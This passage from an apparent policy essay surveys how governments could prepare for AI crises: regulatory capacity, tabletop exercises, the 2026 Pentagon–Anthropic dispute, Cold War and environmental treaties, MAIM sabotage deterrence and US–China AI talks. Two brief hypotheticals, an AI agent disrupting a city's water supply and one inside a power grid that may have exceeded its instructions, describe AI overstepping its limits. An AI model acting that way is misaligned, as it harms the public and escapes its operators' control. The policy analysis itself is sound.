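Governments would first set up ways to get information. Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a government agency, and auditors would later check both. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company hasn't broken any rule. Governments would also run their own tests on models and set security standards to keep other countries from stealing the models.

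Agencies would need people who understand these issues. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than today's rules require and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists who could help in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American equivalent receives, and they consider even the British budget far too small.

Rules would have to be easy to update. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had taken effect, legislators would have had to pass a new law to cover DeepSeek's model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models count, with elected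 officials overseeing the agency.

They would postpone licences, bans on research and other strict rules. They would also stop Congress from cancelling state AI laws before it had decided what should replace them. Only 27 bills passed by Congress in 2023 became law, so a gap in regulation might last for years. They disagree with Barnett and Scher in rejecting a moratorium on developing frontier AI, although both groups want governments to have more options later.

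The plan is "radical" mainly because of its budget. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost unlimited money on these measures because, with so much at stake, even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. But the same reasoning applies to hospital backups and pandemic defences, which also have some chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a government can't give all of them unlimited money. Experts are scarce too, and someone testing models for one agency can't inspect security for another at the same time.

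Keeping the capacity may be harder than building it. If eight years pass without an AI crisis, an agency with more experts than it needs will be easy to cut, as were the American grants for health emergencies that shrank between 2002 and 2020. Even an agency that is ready to act has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. Companies will usually be able to argue that it isn't, so waiting for certainty could mean never regulating.

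Winter and Bullock also consider the danger that a government would abuse its new capacity, so they leave out any expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which earlier writers on AI policy had often favoured. They argue that most of what they propose helps a government protect people without making it much more able to threaten them. This is convincing for whistleblower protection and safety tests, but less so for detailed secret reports, from which a hostile administration could also learn where a company is vulnerable.

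### Rehearsing the first days

Officials with good information can still lose time working out who should do what. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila.

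The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. In the first round, criminals used it to carry out many cyberattacks. The officials could pressure the developer, but doing so meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

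| What held the officials back | What they wanted to have in place beforehand |
|---|---|
| They debated whether the attacks were a national crisis | Agreed triggers for treating an AI incident as one |
| They didn't know which vital systems were most exposed | Regular reviews of cyberdefences |
| They relied on the developer's own account of its model | Independent testers, and rules on what developers must tell the government |
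| Broad public warnings were of little use | Specific advice for the organisations most at risk |
| International negotiations were too slow | Agreements that could take effect quickly |

Three exercises with at most 60 people can't show how often governments would make these mistakes. RAND also chose a scenario in which the government depended on the developer, and nobody ran a comparison group that had agreed on its triggers in advance. The exercises are most useful for finding problems. Anyone who thinks the government could handle such an attack can ask the same officials to show which systems they would protect first.

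Mengesha's proposal for a Scenario Response Registry would make such rehearsals routine. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan listing what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would then compare the plans.

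Suppose an AI agent is disrupting a city's water supply. The water company expects the cloud provider to shut the agent down within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Although each plan looks sensible alone, together they leave the city without water for days. The registry could reveal this conflict while there is still time to change the plans or the law.

Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha proposes starting small partly because other fields took decades to develop their coordination, often after disasters, and there may not be that much time to prepare for AI.

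The registry could fail in several ways, some of which Mengesha acknowledges. Organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or companies might persuade the panel to leave out scenarios that would embarrass them. A complete set of plans could also make everyone too confident. Surprise drills would help expose all three problems, because they can test, for example, whether a cloud provider that promises to act within an hour can do so. The plans would also be useful to attackers, so the authority would have to keep many of them secret. The public would then know less about what officials and companies had agreed to do on its behalf.

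### Two American cases from 2026

In 2026, the United States dealt with two AI questions by adapting existing executive authority. The first was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

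The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court considered it retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk, and the third dissented.

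The appeals court also accepted the need for haste, allowing the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

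The military has good reason to want to know that a supplier won't change or withdraw an important system during a war. Winter and Bullock, writing before either ruling, thought the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they added that a government might badly need to cut off an AI company quickly in a genuine emergency. If Congress abolished the power, the government would lose that option.

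A better remedy would be for Congress to settle in ordinary law what limits an AI company may place on military use, and which kinds of risk justify a blacklisting. It could also let the Pentagon act at once but require a hearing within two weeks. Instead, the company and its customers spent months under a designation whose legality two courts disagreed about. The same disagreement complicates another of Winter and Bullock's proposals, that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, because someone would have to tell the system which court's ruling to follow.

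The second case was much less contentious. On 4 October, shortly after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

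A task force like this can bring together people who control intelligence, consumer protection and money within days, which would have saved time in RAND's exercises. But its leaders are senior officials who already have demanding jobs and can't test models or review water companies' defences themselves, so they need an agency with enough technical staff to do it. A president can also close a task force as quickly as create one. The Biden administration had planned to make companies building the most advanced models report their safety tests to the government. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. Officials abandoned the plan after the next president revoked the executive order behind it.

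## International arrangements that can outlast repeated crises

The American plan to have AI companies report their safety tests didn't survive a change of president. An agreement between rival countries has to survive changes of leadership on both sides, as well as unrelated wars and trade disputes. Some Cold War arrangements did so for decades, while others stopped working when relations were at their worst. Comparing them suggests what an agreement on AI would need.

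### Contact that continues in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent urgent telegrams to Moscow by handing them to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think.

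Operators tested the Moscow–Washington hotline every hour, so it was working when war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. In year 17 of the thirty-year illustration, a similar message might have shortened the nine days on alert.

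A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. In August 2022, China had cancelled several military talks to protest against an American politician's visit to Taiwan.

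The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, depended less on political leaders. The two countries' warships had been following each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement requires crews to signal what they are about to do and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies meet every year to review the incidents.

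In October 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean while their allies fought another Middle Eastern war, and the crews largely followed the rules of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Both had a professional interest in avoiding collisions, and naval officers could deal with most complaints before they became diplomatic quarrels. But the agreement couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

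Military engineers could draw up similar rules for automated weapons, such as a ban on drones locking their targeting radar onto the other side's aircraft in peacetime. The rules would be harder to apply to cyberattacks. A captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing, but an engineer who finds an AI agent inside a power grid may not know which country sent it or whether it has exceeded its instructions.

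### Rules that change without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. In 1990 governments decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

They could move this quickly because the protocol has two procedures for changing the rules. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the limits on a chemical already covered takes an adjustment, which binds every member six months after official notice, with no further ratification. Members try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they can't, an adjustment can pass with a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the developing countries. Expert panels review the science, the environmental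 effects and the available technology at least every four years, so members regularly get new evidence.

Scientists can also check compliance without anyone's permission, because the chemicals mix into the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

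An AI agreement could copy the two procedures. Governments might ratify a duty to test whether powerful models can help with biological weapons, then let an expert body update the tests and the definition of "powerful" every six months. That would deal with the problem in year 26, when old tests no longer fit new systems.

The Montreal Protocol's success would be hard to repeat with AI. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute to sell in place of more capable models. Air sampling can reveal CFC emissions, but an AI agreement would need inspections or some other source of information to detect dangerous models.

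### Warnings with a deadline

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, two years after the respiratory disease SARS spread to more than two dozen countries. A country has 48 hours to assess an urgent health event, then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event could matter internationally. WHO can also ask a country to confirm unofficial reports, and the country should give a first reply within 24 hours.

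Covid-19 tested these deadlines. WHO's office in China noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, so WHO declared an international emergency only on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January.

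The panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. An earlier declaration would therefore have helped only countries that were ready to act on it. WHO couldn't force China to share information or other countries to prepare. Governments amended the regulations in 2024 and added a higher level of alert for pandemics, but the United States rejected the changes and has since left WHO.

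Three days would be far too long to wait for the first warning of some AI incidents. WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries in one day in May 2017. An AI agreement might require an unconfirmed first warning within an hour and a fuller report after three days. In 2020, a country that reported an outbreak could expect others to close their borders to it. Governments would be more willing to send early warnings about AI if other countries promised not to treat them as admissions of fault.

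### Treaties that run out

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two countries exchanged detailed data on their forces every six months.

Verification under New START failed in stages. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the two presidents had used it in 2021. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

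An earlier treaty, START I, also expired before its replacement was ready, in December 2009. The two governments were on better terms then and promised to keep working in the spirit of the old treaty. The new one took effect 14 months later. A fixed expiry date does little harm unless relations are bad, when it can end the agreement altogether.

The usual danger with an agreement between rivals is that it ends too soon, so it helps if the agreement continues by default instead of needing renewal. Suppose a treaty must be renewed every five years, and relations are bad enough to block renewal 30% of the time. It has to get through five renewals to last 30 years, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.7^5, or 17%. A treaty that continues until somebody withdraws, with a 2% chance of withdrawal each year, has a 55% chance. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, renews itself every three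 years unless one side gives notice. Expiry dates are, by contrast, a sensible limit on a government's emergency powers, where the danger is that the powers last too long.

| Arrangement | How the rules stay current | How members check on one another | What happens if leaders do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Short agreements to update the equipment | Hourly tests | It continues |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yearly meetings of naval officers | Crews watch each other | It renews itself |
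| Montreal Protocol | Expert reviews and binding adjustments | Reported data and air measurements | It continues |
| International Health Regulations | Amendments that bind countries unless they reject them | Mostly governments' own reports | They continue |
| New START | Important changes needed ratification | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | It expired |

New START had the most thorough checks and was the only one of the five agreements to end. It also required much more of governments than the others did, since a hotline, for example, doesn't require anyone to give up a weapon. The other four may therefore have lasted partly because they were easy to keep. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that an agreement can be demanding and durable, but it dealt with an easier problem. A worldwide halt to frontier AI development would be more like New START, because governments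 would have to keep admitting inspectors through every crisis.

### Using a crisis to reach agreement

Many people expect governments to take AI agreements seriously only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, and ask how to prepare. They think binding agreement is nearly impossible now because the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry and China won't give outsiders access to confidential models. A focusing event, a rare and highly visible crisis that makes previously blocked policy possible, could briefly change that.

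The paper compares three crises, chosen because the responses to them were so different. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries intervened heavily. Governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board, and regulators agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. All the major economies were in trouble at the same time, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading.

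The WannaCry cyberattack disrupted a third of England's health service trusts and cost the service £92 million. The response relied on informal networks. Security companies shared information with Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre, and a lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had both the authority and a prepared procedure.

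The paper presents Covid-19 as a warning. Each government largely improvised its own response, and governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises mostly speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. They expect agreement to be most likely when the cause is clear, all the major powers suffer, people trust the relevant experts, and an institution is already in place. Three cases are too few to test this, and the paper isn't presented as a full survey. The next table adds three nuclear accidents.

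| Crisis | International body already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Financial Stability Forum and G20 | A stronger board and stricter bank rules |
| Fukushima, 2011 | International Atomic Energy Agency | A non-binding action plan |
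| WannaCry, 2017 | None with clear authority | Little change |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | WHO | A 2025 agreement without enforcement |

An institution was ready in five of the six crises, but only two of those five led quickly to strong new rules. Having an institution in place therefore seems helpful but not sufficient. The same agency handled all three nuclear accidents, so its presence can't explain why only Chernobyl produced treaties. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and the Soviet government had hidden the accident from neighbouring countries, which then wanted warnings to be legally required. That requirement already existed by the time of Fukushima.

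The paper explains WHO's failure partly by calling it weak. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since after any failure we could say the institution hadn't been strong enough. It would be fairer to rate institutions' strength before a crisis and then see what they achieved. These six cases are also famous, and nobody has counted the crises that people forgot because nothing came of them.

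Governments sometimes agree without a disaster, too. They kept Antarctica free of military bases in 1959 and banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967.

### Agreements written in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements now and keeping them ready. Negotiators would first settle the main duties, the wording and how to monitor compliance. They would write each agreement in separate parts, so that governments could adopt the section on financial failures without waiting for the one on biological weapons. Existing bodies would enforce the agreements where possible. For instance, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis procedures to market crashes caused by AI systems.

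The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of climate-warming refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol, is a good example of the value of having a draft ready. A full American-led draft had existed for years, so countries could finish quickly once they were ready to agree. The amendment is not an example of the value of a crisis, because it came from years of ordinary negotiation and no sudden disaster preceded it.

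Drafts on AI would also go out of date. One from 2027 might refer to training runs of a certain size, which could mean little by 2035. Officials would have to revise the drafts every year or two, and a small permanent group could do that at a tiny fraction of the cost of one crisis. If crises recur, the group would have several chances to use its drafts, though each new crisis could draw attention away from the last before anyone signed an agreement.

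The paper also proposes international rapid-response teams that would help diagnose an AI incident, limit the damage and coordinate countries' responses. The WHO already sends experts to disease outbreaks in this way. The teams could belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They could start among countries that already share intelligence, which would make them quicker to set up but less useful in a dispute with China. If American and British experts concluded that a Chinese system had caused a blackout, the Chinese government would have little reason to believe them. A neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland might host a second team that includes Chinese experts.

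### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some researchers expect rivals to restrain each other mainly through threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any major power would try to disable a rival's project before it produced an AI system capable of dominating the world, and that because every government knows this, none can count on winning.

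Sabotage could escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that sabotage would come before the dangerous system was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage could therefore work even if nobody knew who had done it. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and inspections would make sabotage less likely to start a war.

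MAIM depends on governments knowing when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies approach the obvious red line, a fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help, gradually, so there is no clear moment to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because MAIM relies on threats to secure inspections and on inspections to know when to make threats.

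Sabotage might also achieve too little. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. An AI company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, though more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a rival is useful in itself, and that large data centres are difficult to hide or protect. They expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think threats can work without precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave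 the grid alone.

Even if MAIM worked today, it would be unlikely to work for 30 years. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips now, and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would need about 100, which would fit in an ordinary room. Saboteurs who can find a huge data centre can't watch every room. If threats of sabotage had prevented large projects, a small secret one would also be more tempting, because no larger project could outpace it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms will make such deterrence temporary, although it adds that a race would carry its own risk of escalation.

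The risk of a mistaken attack also accumulates over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that one country attacks because of bad intelligence, the risk is about 10% over five years and 45% over 30. Barnett and Scher think governments could make the standoff more stable by improving what each side can see and disrupt. Governments would have to repeat that work for every new generation of technology.

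Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, want it to hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. MAIM could give governments time to reach an agreement like New START, but it can't replace one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another under President Biden. When Trump visited Beijing two years later, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the talks began shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September.

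The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments made nearly identical written commitments, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese government's version uses "AI" instead.

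The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on detail, but quotes a Beijing analyst who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make relations more durable. The hotline and the naval agreement give some reason to hope that such contact can help.

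The result of the November meeting in Shenzhen is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are different promises, since an automated battery that shoots down an incoming missile without human involvement would break the first but perhaps not the second. The same might be true of the air defences in year 17.

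Bessent gave this account in a CNBC interview. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it.

Shared wording matters because the two governments' accounts have differed before. After the May summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed that Iran can't have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. Both sides promised "strategic stability", but Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that they meant different things by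 it. Vague wording can help leaders end a summit on good terms, but an officer who has to decide whether the other side has broken a promise needs to know what was promised.

The choice of negotiators is another weakness. Fudan University researchers, citing Reuters, wrote in May that the two sides' trade teams were doing most of the coordination for the AI talks. They considered this practical because those teams meet often. But in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and its future now depends on a meeting in Miami in mid-December. If the tariff talks collapse, the same people may stop discussing AI. Separate technical staff, like the officers who ran the naval agreement, would be more likely to continue the AI talks.

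### The UN panel and the safety institutes

The United Nations has more members but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who are to summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it. It planned the first two dialogues for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members but couldn't block the appointments.

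The UN's scientific panel on AI resembles the Montreal Protocol's expert reviews, and its yearly report suits a fast-moving subject better than one every four years. The big difference is that members of the Protocol can turn a finding into a binding limit, while the UN's Global Dialogue can only discuss one. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI.

The network of AI safety institutes has the technical staff that the UN lacks. Its members have tested models together, and some have agreements with leading developers for early access to models. But China doesn't belong to the network. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis and enough money to carry them out.

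| Arrangement | Are both the US and China involved? | Most useful feature | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | Matching written commitments | No published definition of an incident |
| Understanding on military AI | Yes | The leaders' personal backing | No explanation of how it will work |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | China supports them; the US opposed the panel | Regular scientific reports | No power to make rules |
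| Safety institute network | Only the US | Experts who already test models together | No formal role in a crisis |

None of these arrangements yet allows a government to verify what a rival is building. The incident channel is the most promising for a long run of crises, because it requires little of either side and could prevent much confusion. For it to be useful, both governments would need to name the people who answer it, staff it around the clock and test it daily. They could also promise to keep it open during disputes over Taiwan or tariffs, and agree that sending a warning doesn't mean accepting blame.

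The two countries could first use the channel for messages about incidents that embarrass nobody, such as a criminal group's AI agent attacking hospitals in both countries. If operators had exchanged fifty such messages by year 17, they would at least know whom to contact when the air defences went on alert.
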